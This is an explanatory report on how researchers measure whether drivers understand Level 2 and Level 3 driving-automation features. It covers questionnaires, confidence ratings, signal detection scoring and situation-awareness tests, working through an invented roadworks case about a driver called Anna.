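# Testing whether drivers understand and can override AI features in cars

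## What would show that a driver understands an AI feature and can control it?

Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches with little help from the driver. Some also have a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, or a voice assistant that answers questions and changes settings. In almost all of these cars, the driver still has tasks to do, which change as features switch on and off. Researchers, regulators and safety-rating bodies therefore want to know whether ordinary drivers can tell what the features are doing and can overrule them. A car can have clear displays and working controls without its driver being able to do either, and nobody can observe a driver's understanding directly.

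### The features, and who is responsible for driving

Engineers classify driving automation on a six-level scale, which the standards body SAE International sets out in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 the driver does everything, and at Level 1 (driver assistance) the car handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 system (partial automation) handles both, but the driver must supervise at all times; in everyday use, "driver assistance" covers Level 2 as well. A Level 3 system (conditional automation) drives by itself under set conditions, and the driver may stop supervising until the system issues a request to resume. A Level 4 system doesn't need the driver to take over within its permitted area or conditions, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere. Drivers can confuse Levels 2 and 3 because the wheel turns by itself at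 both, and Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, point out that a single car on sale today may offer both.

Most Level 2 systems combine two older features. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle in front, while lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. 郑 cites an official figure in *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (2026) that 70.5% of new cars in China had Level 2 systems in the first part of 2026; the first Level 3 models there drive only in designated areas.

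Under Level 2 the driver is responsible for all of the driving, even when the car starts a manoeuvre by itself, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The regulation is the international rule for approving Level 2 systems, which it calls Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS). Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system despite its name, so its users remain responsible for the driving, as TechSpot noted in *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). However, a court can divide the damages from a crash between driver and manufacturer when the driver has fallen asleep with hands off the wheel and the car's alarm has failed to sound. A Chinese lawyer quoted by 郑 describes this as a common pattern in Level 2 crashes.

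Under Level 3, a driver's legal responsibility depends on the country. In Germany, the driver remains legally in control but may turn their attention away from the road, according to the reinsurer Gen Re. The driver must resume driving at once when it is obvious that the conditions for using the system no longer hold, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. A draft Chinese traffic law would shift liability to the carmaker while Level 3 functions are active, as Huang reported in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (2026).

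In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects a "user-in-charge", meaning someone who is in a position to take control but is not driving, from prosecution for the way the car drives. Under the Act's provisions on *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), that protection ends once the car has issued a "transition demand" and the time for responding has run out. A person can therefore lose the protection without having noticed the demand. *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by 39 Essex Chambers, explains that the car must still cope safely if the person never responds. These provisions were not yet in force when the British Department for Transport published *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies of Level 2 driving.

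Driver monitoring and conversational assistants do no driving. Driver monitoring uses sensors and software to infer from gaze, head position or hands whether the driver is attentive. A conversational assistant answers spoken questions and carries out commands, such as changing the temperature or the route. SAE International's levels of driving automation exclude systems that only inform or warn the driver about hazards, because they do not change the driver's role. By the same reasoning, neither a monitoring camera nor an assistant that only talks takes over any of that role. UNECE also acknowledges that current monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind has wandered.

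### The basic terms

The driver and car communicate through the human-machine interface (HMI), which includes the displays, sounds, vibrations and controls. Transparency is the extent to which a system makes its state, abilities, limits and intentions available to the driver. An inspector can check much of a system's transparency without a driver present.

A mental model is what a driver believes about what a system does, how it works and where it fails. In *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (2025), Novakazi describes it as mostly static knowledge that experience revises, and argues that earlier experience and expectations shape it before the first drive. Product names probably shape it too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving them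 only the names. Of those who answered about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names (IIHS, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019).

Mode awareness is narrower and more fleeting. It means knowing which functions are active now and which tasks remain with the driver. Plum and Shi note that some researchers also count general knowledge of all the car's modes as mode awareness. That knowledge fits better under the mental model, because a driver can have all of it and still be wrong about what is switched on, an error called mode confusion.

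Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will help when the driver is uncertain and has something to lose. The Department for Transport explains that this trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do. A driver who overestimates a system should therefore trust it less after learning its limits.

Override is the driver's own decision to overrule or correct the system by steering, braking, accelerating or giving a command. Takeover is when the driver resumes driving after the system requests it or reaches a limit. A driver who brakes early because a merging lorry looks dangerous has overridden the system, while one who brakes because a chime has sounded and the lane is ending has taken over. The two need different tests, even when the driver's action is the same. Because the driver chooses when to override, an override test should check whether the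 driver's input overrules the system and whether the driver knows how to overrule it. Since a 2014 amendment, the Vienna Convention on road traffic has also required assistance systems either to meet UN technical rules or to let the driver override them or switch them off at any time, according to the German patent office, DPMA.

In a takeover, the driver must take control at a moment they did not choose, perhaps while reading. The system may signal this with a takeover request, and the time budget is the time between that request and the moment the driver must be in control. In a silent failure, the system fails or reaches a limit without a request, and the driver has only the road and the car's motion as cues. The German duty to resume control in obvious circumstances rests on the assumption that drivers can respond to these cues alone.

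### From signal to action

In an invented case, Anna is driving on a motorway with adaptive cruise control and lane centring both on. Roadworks have left the lane markings so faint that the car's camera can no longer detect them, and lane centring switches off. Cruise control stays on, so for the moment the car has gone from Level 2 to Level 1. A small steering-wheel icon on the dashboard turns from green to grey, but no alert sounds. The road is straight until a bend twelve seconds ahead, and the car's speed and distance from the car in front are steady. Anna therefore feels nothing that contradicts her belief that the car is still steering.

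For Anna to get round it because she understood the car, five things have to happen:

1. The signal is present. The icon changes when lane centring stops.
2. She notices it.
3. She interprets it correctly. Grey means that the car has stopped steering, and not that lane centring is on with nothing to correct.
4. She uses it to predict what the car will do, which is to hold its speed and run straight on at the bend.
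5. She acts in time, with her hands on the wheel and the car still in its lane.

A test of an early step gives little evidence about a later one. Anna doesn't need to be in the car for an inspector to confirm that the icon changes colour. An eye tracker can confirm that her gaze crossed the icon, but she may have looked at it without taking it in. A quiz on dashboard symbols would test whether she can interpret the icon, but only in a quiet room with someone pointing at it. Even with good results on all three tests, she might not expect the car to run wide.

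Drivers do fail at these separate points. In a French simulator study that the Department for Transport reviewed, 38% of drivers in the hands-on group didn't know that the system could deactivate itself; they ignored the indicator or mistook it for something else. The same review covers a survey of 838 Volvo drivers, many of whom struggled to tell "available but not active" from "active but not currently intervening", the same two states that Anna's grey icon could mean.

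In the study closest to her case, IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos shot from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz and asked whether cruise control and lane centring were active and, if not, why not. Half of them first had a short orientation on the icons. Most of the untrained volunteers struggled to identify when lane centring was inactive. Many of the trained ones got it right but often could not explain the reason. To expect another drop-out at the next roadworks, a driver needs to know that faint markings caused the first one, not only that grey means "off". The volunteers were watching a screen and answering questions about the features, so the study does not show how many would have noticed the change unprompted, or steered in time.

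On a real road, a signal can get as far as a prompt response and still fail. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, put 16 drivers in a modified Volvo on a city highway in Gothenburg. The car had a working Level 2 system, and a hidden human driver simulated a Level 3 system. Every participant received an explanation of both beforehand and tried two displays, one of which the researchers had designed to be more explicit about the driver's responsibilities. They still recorded 25 cases of mode confusion among eight of the drivers, 10 with the sparser display and 15 with the more explicit one. (The study was too small to rank the displays, and that was not its purpose.)

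In two further cases, the Level 3 system issued a takeover request and the participant shifted their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the two buttons needed to take control. Both participants had noticed the request but misunderstood it, thinking it was about where their hands were.

### Valid measures

A test is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. An eye test that lets people memorise the chart will give consistent scores but is a poor measure of eyesight. Validity is a constant problem for tests of understanding because researchers have to infer a state of mind from something visible, such as an answer, a glance or a hand on the wheel. Plum and Shi, of Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, know of no established standard method for measuring awareness of driving modes.

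Their example is a driver with a Level 2 system who picks up a phone and answers a text from a spouse. The driver may believe that the car is in an automated mode, or may know that it is not and text anyway. An observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, but only the first is mode confusion, and a clearer mode display would not help in the second. Correct behaviour does not show understanding either, because a driver who is wrong about the active mode may do the right thing by coincidence or because the interface design led them to it.

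An example with invented numbers shows how far this can distort a result. Suppose 100 drivers approach Anna's bend, and a researcher counts a driver as aware if both hands are on the wheel. Sixty drivers know that lane centring is off, and 54 of them are holding the wheel. The other 40 do not know, but 20 of them are holding the wheel out of habit. The researcher therefore counts 74 aware drivers, when only 60 are aware and 20 of the 74 do not know that lane centring is off. If all 40 had held the wheel out of habit, the count would have risen to 94, although no more drivers would have known.

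Behaviour is still worth measuring. Whether the car stayed in its lane is a valid measure of whether the driver got round that bend safely, and the lucky drivers count as successes. But it is a poor measure of what they knew, and so a poor guide to how they would fare at a different limit. Plum and Shi recommend combining measures to rule out rival explanations. A researcher could record Anna's hands and gaze and also ask her what the car is doing and what it will do next, although the question may prompt her to look at the icon.

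### Feeling informed, trusting and being pleased

Opinion questionnaires are easier to run than tests of understanding, but they don't measure understanding. They can show whether drivers like a display, trust the system and feel that they understand it.

Drivers' ratings of their own understanding are an unreliable measure of what they know. The Department for Transport cites two studies in which drivers rated their understanding highly but did poorly on knowledge tests, particularly on the system's limits. Men rated their understanding higher than women did, but the two groups scored about the same. A study of users in China found that self-ratings broadly matched test results, though its researchers were wary of the comparison because the scoring methods differed. Self-ratings may be usable in some groups, but a tester would have to demonstrate that first.

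Drivers' agreement that they must monitor a feature is not much better evidence that they understand it. In a survey of Tesla owners and non-owners in the same review, respondents generally agreed that they had to keep monitoring Autopilot (an average of 3.87 out of 5), but about 20% wrongly answered that drivers could take their hands off the wheel while it was active. Only 9% of more than 700 participants knew that Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night, and owners did no better than people who had never owned a Tesla.

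Trust scores have a different defect, which is that they don't account for what the cars can do. The review reports an average of four out of five among 369 Canadian users of Level 2 systems, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they trust their cars too much.

Drivers can be more satisfied with a design that they understand less well. IIHS observes that sounds may help drivers notice that a feature has switched off, but that drivers often find them annoying. If a carmaker used only satisfaction scores to choose between a chime and a silent grey icon, it might well choose the icon, and Anna would reach the bend still believing that the car was steering.

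## How can a driver's mental model be measured?

A mental model is a set of beliefs, and most researchers measure it with questionnaires that ask drivers what they believe. Some interview drivers or show them a traffic scene and ask what the car will do next, and others watch people drive and infer their beliefs from what they do. None of these methods captures the whole mental model. Few studies have checked whether drivers who do better on these measures also drive more safely, so the relationship is unclear.

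### True-or-false questionnaires

Researchers usually have drivers mark statements about a feature as true or false. For the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (2020), researchers at the University of Iowa wrote a questionnaire of 20 such statements about adaptive cruise control. They include the false statement that the system will steer to keep the vehicle in its lane and the true statement that it may not correctly detect stopped vehicles.

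A questionnaire like this is quick, and every driver answers the same items. It needs separate scores for abilities and limits, because drivers tend to know what a feature does much better than where it fails. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, gave the Iowa questions to people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. These owners got 68.6% of the items right overall, but 89.5% of those on functions and only 57.5% of those on limits. Anna, the driver in the invented roadworks case, needs to know whether faint markings can switch lane centring off, but she could get that item wrong and still have a respectable total.

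Even the new owners' 57.5% slightly overstates what they knew, because they could gain marks by guessing. Of the 15 items on limits in their questionnaire, 12 were true-or-false statements and three were open questions. A driver who guessed all 12 and left the open questions blank would average six right out of 15, or 40%.

Researchers also learn only about the beliefs they ask about, and a statement can give a driver a new idea. Someone who has never wondered whether the car detects stopped vehicles may work out, when asked, that it sometimes doesn't.

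### Confidence ratings

A true-or-false score doesn't distinguish a driver who is sure of the answer from one who guessed correctly. Carney and colleagues therefore asked the owners to rate their confidence after each true-or-false answer, from 1 (none) to 4 (high). After six months, they sorted the 37 owners who finished the study into four groups by score and confidence. The largest group, with 12 owners, averaged only 67% correct but rated their confidence at 3.6. Another seven owners scored lower, at 52%, but were also less confident. The confident group is probably the bigger worry, since a driver who feels sure has no reason to open the manual or watch the car more closely.

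Across all 37 owners, average confidence rose from 2.8 to 3.4 over the six months. The average score rose from 68.6% to 74.9%, but that increase could be due to chance.

Adding a confidence rating to every item doubles the number of questions. Huang, Yan and He (2023), in *Assessing Drivers’ Mental Model of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, avoided this in a survey of 287 Chinese owners of cars with Level 2 systems. They asked the drivers to rate each of 49 statements once, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"), and told them that 3 or below meant leaning towards "disagree".

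They then scored the ratings in two ways. The simpler method counts ratings of 4, 5 and 6 as "agree" and calculates the percentage of statements the driver got right. In the other, a driver earns a full point for a perfect answer and loses a fifth of a point for each step away from it, so a 4 on a true statement earns 0.6.

The graded score uses more of the information in the answers, but it depends on boldness as well as knowledge. A hesitant driver who leans the right way on all 49 statements but answers only 3 or 4 scores 60 out of 100. A bold driver who answers only 1 or 6 and is right about 60% of the time gets the same score, despite getting about 20 statements wrong.

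### Signal detection scoring

Percent correct also depends on how many of the statements are true. In the Chinese questionnaire, 34 of the 49 statements were true, so a driver who agreed with all of them would have scored 69% without knowing anything about the car.

Huang and colleagues dealt with this by borrowing from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out real signals from noise. Applied to a list of abilities, some real and some invented, it needs two figures for each driver. The hit rate is the share of real abilities that the driver accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of invented ones that the driver accepts. From these a researcher calculates:

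d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, while z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The value d' ("d-prime") measures how well the driver tells real abilities from invented ones, and it is zero for a driver who cannot tell them apart. The value c measures the driver's leaning, and it is negative for someone inclined to say yes and positive for someone inclined to say no.

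Suppose that two drivers each judge 10 real and 10 invented abilities:

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Real abilities accepted | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Invented abilities accepted | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Correct answers | 14 of 20 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| d' | 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 | 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 |
| c | −0.5 × (1.28 + 0) = −0.64 | −0.5 × (0 − 1.28) = +0.64 |

Both drivers score 70% and are equally good at telling real abilities from invented ones, but A overestimates what the car can do and B underestimates it. A may wait for the car to brake for something it cannot detect. B is more likely to brake unnecessarily or leave the feature switched off.

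If the two drivers kept the same hit and false-alarm rates on a questionnaire with 34 real and 15 invented abilities, the same proportions as in the Chinese survey, A would score 78% and B 62%. Judged by percent correct, A, the over-trusting driver, would look much better informed than B, even though d' and c would not change.

The method has its own weaknesses. With only 10 statements of each kind, one answer can change the result considerably. If A accepted a sixth invented ability, d' would fall from 1.28 to 1.03. If a driver accepts all 10 real abilities, the researcher has to adjust the acceptance rate before calculating d', because z(1) is infinite. The method also gives every invented ability the same weight, so wrongly believing that the car can read a road sign counts as much as wrongly believing that it will stop for a stationary lorry.

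In Huang and colleagues' survey, c is also harder to interpret than in the example. They counted both real abilities and real limits as signals, so a driver who said yes might have been agreeing that the car had an ability or that it had a limit. Their c therefore measures how readily drivers say yes, which only partly reflects whether they expect too much of the car. A tester interested in over-trust could calculate c from the abilities alone.

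Huang and colleagues report that d' and c together account for 84% of the variation in percent correct, and that a version for graded answers accounts for 95% of the variation in graded scores. They calculated all of these measures from the same answers, so the high percentages are less impressive than they sound.

In their survey, drivers who rated themselves as more familiar with assistance systems scored higher on percent correct and had a lower c, but familiarity did not predict d'. These drivers said yes more often, which raised their scores because most of the statements were true. With the graded answers, familiarity did predict d', but far less strongly than it predicted c. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (2023), another analysis of the same survey, suggests that a single question about familiarity might give a rough estimate of drivers' knowledge, subject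 to further validation. The link between familiarity and saying yes is a good reason to do that validation before relying on the question.

The same analysis sorted the 287 drivers into four groups by what they knew. Only 27 of them, or 9%, had a good grasp of both adaptive cruise control and lane centring, and 80 were weak on nearly everything. Nobody reached 70 out of 100 on newer functions such as automatic lane changes. The scores were graded, so both hesitation and ignorance lowered them. But the researchers had recruited owners through car forums and owners' groups, and all of them had used the systems, so drivers in general may well know less.

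### Interviews, predictions and behaviour

In an interview, drivers can bring up beliefs that researchers would not have thought to ask about in a questionnaire. *Spaceship, Guardian, Coach* (2019) describes focus groups with people who had recently bought cars with at least two assistance features. Carney and colleagues recount that several of these owners said they had learned most from experimenting and from meeting the systems' limits on the road. Interviews can also help explain behaviour that researchers have already recorded. In one project that Carney and colleagues describe, researchers had driving data from 132 people and interviewed 12 who used the system in different ways.

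Interview answers are harder to compare than questionnaire scores, and few projects have the resources for many interviews. People in a focus group also hear each other's answers, which may influence their own. Still, interviews can support what a questionnaire suggests. Lenneman and colleagues (2020), whose approach Carney and colleagues followed, used repeated interviews to group drivers and also found some who understood little but were very confident, a group they called "misinformed".

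A prediction task comes closer to what a driver has to do on the road. The Iowa questionnaire includes three traffic scenes and asks how the system might behave in each, and why. In one, the driver's car follows Car A round a curve, with Car B nearby. Drivers got credit for answering that the system might pick up Car B because that car was briefly directly ahead, or that the system might lose track of Car A and change speed.

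A tester could do the same for Anna with a film that stops just before the bend, when the lane markings have already faded. If she says that the car will run straight on because it can no longer see the lines, she has applied a rule to a place where nobody mentioned it. The "why" matters, since she might predict the right outcome for the wrong reason. But the tester has chosen when to stop the film, which tells her that something is about to happen, and she has as long as she likes to answer. Huang and colleagues attached photos or videos to 23 of their 49 statements, but drivers still only had to agree or disagree with a statement, so this was not a prediction task. (Asking drivers in mid-journey which features are on at that moment is different again, as it tests mode awareness.)

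Researchers can also infer beliefs from the way people drive. This avoids suggesting ideas to them, but a driver's belief about one of the system's limits may never show, because most journeys don't reach that limit. Signs of knowledge can also fade as drivers gain experience. In *Advanced vehicle technology*, 78 drivers used adaptive cruise control in a simulator. Early on, those with more accurate mental models looked at the road ahead more often than the others. The difference shrank with experience, so it would have been hard to tell the two groups apart by their glances later on.

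### Knowing which features the car has

All of these tests rely on drivers knowing what is installed in their cars, but many don't. For the Delft University of Technology study *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 1,487 American owners whether their cars had adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance. All of them had models from 2021 or later that came with both features as standard, according to a Consumer Reports catalogue. Even so, 17.1% said they did not have adaptive cruise control and 29.4% said they did not have lane keeping assistance.

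The owners also rated their confidence, and 77.5% were very or fully confident about lane keeping assistance, compared with 73.4% for adaptive cruise control, although they were wrong about lane keeping assistance far more often. Owners of newer cars were right about lane keeping assistance more often, with over 90% correct among those with 2025 models and about 61% among those with 2021 models.

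When asked for reasons, owners who were confident and right mostly said they had used the feature. Those who were unsure and wrong were unusually likely to say "I never tried it" or "no prior information." Trying a feature may teach people that they have it, but people who know they have it are also more likely to try it, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects.

Every car in the sample was supposed to have both features, so "yes" was always the right answer, and an owner who said yes to everything would have scored perfectly. In signal detection terms, the researchers could count hits and misses but, as they acknowledge, not false alarms, where an owner believes the car has a feature it lacks. A false alarm is more dangerous than a miss, because the driver may wait for help that the car can't give. The catalogue also may not match what was in each person's car. The researchers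 suggest checking answers against manufacturers' records for individual vehicles, which would fix both problems.

In another Delft study, *I don't know if I use it*, three of the same researchers (Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker, 2026) went back to a survey of 838 licensed drivers and counted how many had answered "I don't know" for each feature. It was 6.4% for adaptive cruise control and 3.7% for lane keeping assistance. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the American owners, who were different people answering a different question. But one would expect them to be lower, since only drivers who realise they are unsure will choose "I don't know", while those who are confidently mistaken will answer yes or no.

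### When to give the test

A driver's score also depends on what they have been told and what they have experienced on the road. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of an adaptive cruise control system and followed their mental models and trust over time. A realistic description covered all the potential failures, an idealised one mentioned none, and a third was wrong. Carney and colleagues cite this among several studies in which people's mental models became more realistic with experience, whatever they had believed at the start.

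A test given just after a salesperson's explanation mostly measures the effect of that explanation. To learn what ordinary owners believe, testers have to record what those owners were told and how much they have driven since.

In Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues' *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC) drove the same route 10 times over two months. They learned quickly on the first drive, and their learning levelled off after the fifth, at about 115 miles. But they seemed less aware of the system's limits they had not come across themselves.

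A later simulator experiment suggests that the kind of experience matters as well as the amount. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (2023) covers 16 beginners who drove in four sessions about a week apart. One group met only routine events, such as slow vehicles ahead, while the other also met rare ones, such as a vehicle straddling two lanes. The group with only routine events needed all four sessions to reach the level the other group reached after one. With 16 people, the size of that advantage is very uncertain, though it fits the on-road results of the earlier study.

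Owning a car for longer does not guarantee a better score either. In the Chinese survey, people who had owned their cars for less than a year scored higher than longer-term owners. Among Carney and colleagues' new owners, the two groups with high final scores had gained 15 and 25 percentage points over six months, while the two with low final scores had lost 4 and 11. Some of that contrast arises because the researchers formed the groups from the final scores, so owners who happened to do well on the last test landed in the groups that "improved".

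### Does a better score go with safer driving?

The 2020 AAA Foundation study compared drivers who knew a lot about adaptive cruise control with drivers who knew little. To form the two groups, the researchers screened 231 people with four multiple-choice questions, excluded the 91 who got exactly two right, and recruited low scorers and high scorers from the rest.

The researchers then used training to widen the gap between the two groups. The "weak" group learned how to switch the system on and set the speed. The "strong" group also saw diagrams and descriptions of the system's limits, and got fuller answers to any questions. On the longer questionnaire afterwards, the strong group averaged 93% and the weak group 66%. On the questions about limits alone, the averages were 92% and 47%. At the end of the study, 95% of the strong group said their knowledge had improved, but so did 92% of the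 weak group.

The 39 drivers in each group spent about 40 minutes on a simulated highway with adaptive cruise control. At three points the system failed to react to something ahead: a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a vehicle that had drifted towards the edge of the lane. More drivers in the strong group switched the system off for the motorcycle, but the two groups were about equally likely to do so for the other two.

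Among drivers who switched it off, those in the strong group tended to do so sooner (p = 0.07, just short of statistical significance) and kept a greater distance from the obstacle (p = 0.04). The weak group had five collisions and the strong group had three, too few to draw a firm conclusion.

Drivers with higher questionnaire scores also tended to react faster in all three events. The correlations were between −0.31 and −0.36, so scores accounted for roughly 10% to 13% of the variation in how quickly drivers switched the system off. In a fourth event, where the system did detect a slow vehicle and began to brake, the researchers found no correlation. In *Mapping drivers' mental models of adaptive cruise control to performance*, the journal version of the study, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues attribute the slower reactions to uncertainty about what the system would do.

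These results are good evidence that a large difference in knowledge goes with a difference in driving, but they have three limitations. The study left out people with middling scores, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would be among drivers in general. The researchers also did not assign people to the groups at random. Eighteen of the strong group had driven a car with adaptive cruise control before, compared with three of the weak group, so practice may explain part of the difference. Finally, the reaction times exclude drivers who never switched the system off.

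Carney and colleagues' six-month study was a tougher test, because its drivers were ordinary owners whom nobody had trained to have good or bad mental models. At the end, 27 of them drove through the same simulated events. Their mental model scores did not predict how quickly they braked or steered in any of the three events where the system failed to react.

Carney and colleagues blame the small sample, and they may be right. A study of 27 drivers would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.35 more than half the time. When they added the drivers from the earlier study, higher scores again went with faster reactions in all three events. But the combined sample includes the two groups that researchers had selected and trained to be different. Much of this result therefore repeats the earlier one, and it isn't independent evidence that a questionnaire can identify the riskier drivers among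 ordinary owners.

Comparing whole groups is more informative. On average, the new owners scored between the weak and strong groups on the questionnaire. They reacted as quickly as the strong group to the drifting vehicle, but more slowly to the motorcycle. Six months of ownership had not prepared them for the motorcycle as well as a short course on the system's limits had prepared the strong group, though many in the strong group had started with more knowledge.

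Knowing a feature's limits could also help drivers avoid danger by changing where they use it. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* cites a survey by Dickie and Boyle (2009) in which drivers who didn't know or weren't sure of the limits of adaptive cruise control were more willing to use it in situations it could not handle. A simulator study cannot detect this benefit if every participant has to switch the system on.

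A better score is most likely to go with safer driving when the questions cover the limit that the driver later meets and the car does nothing about it. Neither AAA Foundation study shows that an owner who scores 80% is safer than one who scores 70%. No one has established what score is good enough, which Carney and colleagues call a key unanswered question. Even a perfect score would not guarantee a safe response, since some drivers crash despite receiving correct instructions.

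### Satisfaction and trust ratings

Much larger surveys exist, but they tend to measure opinions. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), which the German engineering company produced with Kempten University for the international motoring federation FIA, includes a survey of 13,374 drivers. Motoring clubs sent out the questionnaire, and 92% of the answers came from Germany, Austria and Denmark. The survey asked drivers to rate their satisfaction with the systems and their trust in them, but did not test their knowledge. On average, drivers rated their satisfaction with adaptive cruise control at 4.04 out of 5 and their trust in it at 3.76. For lane keeping assistance, the averages were 3.23 and 2.80.

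MdynamiX concludes that adaptive cruise control is improving road safety because drivers accept it, trust it and use it. That follows only if drivers also know when to step in. Driver A from the signal detection example, who believes the car has five abilities it lacks, might well give it a higher trust rating than Driver B would.

The survey's figures on familiarity have a similar problem. Drivers who felt very familiar with lane keeping assistance rated their satisfaction at 3.49, against 1.80 among those who felt unfamiliar. Familiar drivers may understand the feature better, but people who like a feature also use it more and come to feel they know it. MdynamiX notes that most drivers felt comfortable with the systems despite being poorly introduced to them, and suspects that some were misjudging their own abilities.

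Other research gives more reason not to use trust as a measure of knowledge. MdynamiX's literature review includes a survey by DeGuzman and Donmez in which owners understood the systems' limits no better than non-owners did. Owners who used adaptive cruise control more often trusted it less. In the Chinese survey, trust differed with knowledge among drivers who had used their systems for less than a month, but not among those with more than a year's experience.

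Trust can also stay the same while knowledge changes. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) describes an experiment with 26 drivers, some of whom already used adaptive cruise control. After the system failed, drivers had a more accurate idea of how it worked but trusted it as much as before, so their trust ratings alone would not have shown that they had learned anything.

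Opinion surveys are better at showing why people don't use a feature. In the FIA survey, 30.7% of drivers actively switched lane keeping assistance off, and the most common reason, given by 54.4%, was that its interventions were unpleasant. A driver could know all of the system's limits and still turn it off for that reason.

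## Do displays and explanations help drivers know what the car is doing?

Some displays and explanations help, although the best evidence comes from driving simulators. In one experiment, drivers stepped in early more often when they could follow how close adaptive cruise control was to its limits. Other displays mainly made drivers trust the car more or feel more aware. On public roads, a more explicit display has not been enough to prevent drivers from confusing the car's modes.

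A driver's mental model may take months to change, but what the driver knows about the car at a given moment can be out of date within seconds. Researchers have to question or observe the driver at the right time to measure this knowledge, and doing so can change it.

### Measuring momentary understanding

Psychologists call a person's grasp of what is going on around them situation awareness. A widely used definition by the researcher Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. These levels match the noticing, interpreting and predicting that Anna had to do in the invented roadworks case. Mode awareness is the part of situation awareness that concerns the car's own functions.

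Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures this awareness by freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking the driver what was happening. In Anna's case, the tester could stop the drive three seconds after lane centring switches off and ask whether the car is steering and where it will be in five seconds. Some of the freezes should come while lane centring is still on, because otherwise a driver could get the steering question right every time by always answering "no".

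*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) combines 14 earlier reviews from several fields. Of the 38 tools it covers, SAGAT has the most extensive evidence of validity, and the evidence for most of the others was limited. But SAGAT is awkward to use, and it can change what it measures. After one question about the icon, Anna will probably check it before the next freeze. The blank screens also make it partly a memory test, so a driver who knows exactly where to look for the mode but doesn't remember it would fail.

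In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the tester asks questions while the drive continues and the displays stay visible, and records how long each answer takes. A quick, correct answer suggests the driver already knew or could find out easily. However, answering gives the driver more to do, and a question may draw the driver's attention to an icon they had missed. Mode-identification tasks, such as the IIHS videos, have a similar weakness because participants know they are being asked about the mode.

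Drivers can also think aloud as they drive. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson had drivers do this on a Gothenburg highway and matched each driver's commentary to the video. This let them separate mistakes from deliberate experiments, such as pressing the accelerator to see whether it would override the system. But talking takes attention, and it may make drivers think about the mode when they otherwise wouldn't. A driver who doesn't mention the mode may also still know which one the car is in.

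Testers can track Anna's eyes without asking her questions, but a glance at the icon doesn't show that she took it in. Other body measurements are also indirect, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues compare them with direct tests in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*. In a simulator experiment with 48 drivers, reported in *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that drivers who rated their awareness higher showed a drop in a type of brain activity associated with visual attention. The statistical model for that activity explained only about 5% of its variation, so a tester could not use a brain recording to determine whether an individual driver knew what the car was doing.

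A more direct method is to switch a function off without announcing it and see what the driver does. This comes closest to Anna's situation, but it gives only one reliable result per person, because a driver whose lane centring has just switched off will watch for it to happen again. Drivers who hold the wheel out of habit may also respond safely without knowing that the function is off.

The easiest method is to ask drivers to rate their own awareness afterwards. But they cannot take account of things they never noticed, and by then they know how the event ended. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian has good reason to feel that they were paying attention. (Endsley's firm, SA Technologies, lists a 2020 meta-analysis by her on the divergence between objective and subjective measures.)

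A driver who scores well on any of these measures may still respond badly. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies of people operating complex systems, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance.

### Mode indicators on public roads

The simplest way to show drivers what the car is doing is a mode indicator, such as an icon, a coloured line or a short text, and an inspector can award points for it. In an Australian study that the Department for Transport reviewed, drivers repeatedly believed the car was still in automated mode when it had returned to manual control, largely because the feedback was unclear or insufficient. In another study from the same review, some drivers switched the system off by accident, by turning the wheel slightly or bumping the cruise control stalk. They weren't expecting a change,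 so they had no reason to look at the indicator.

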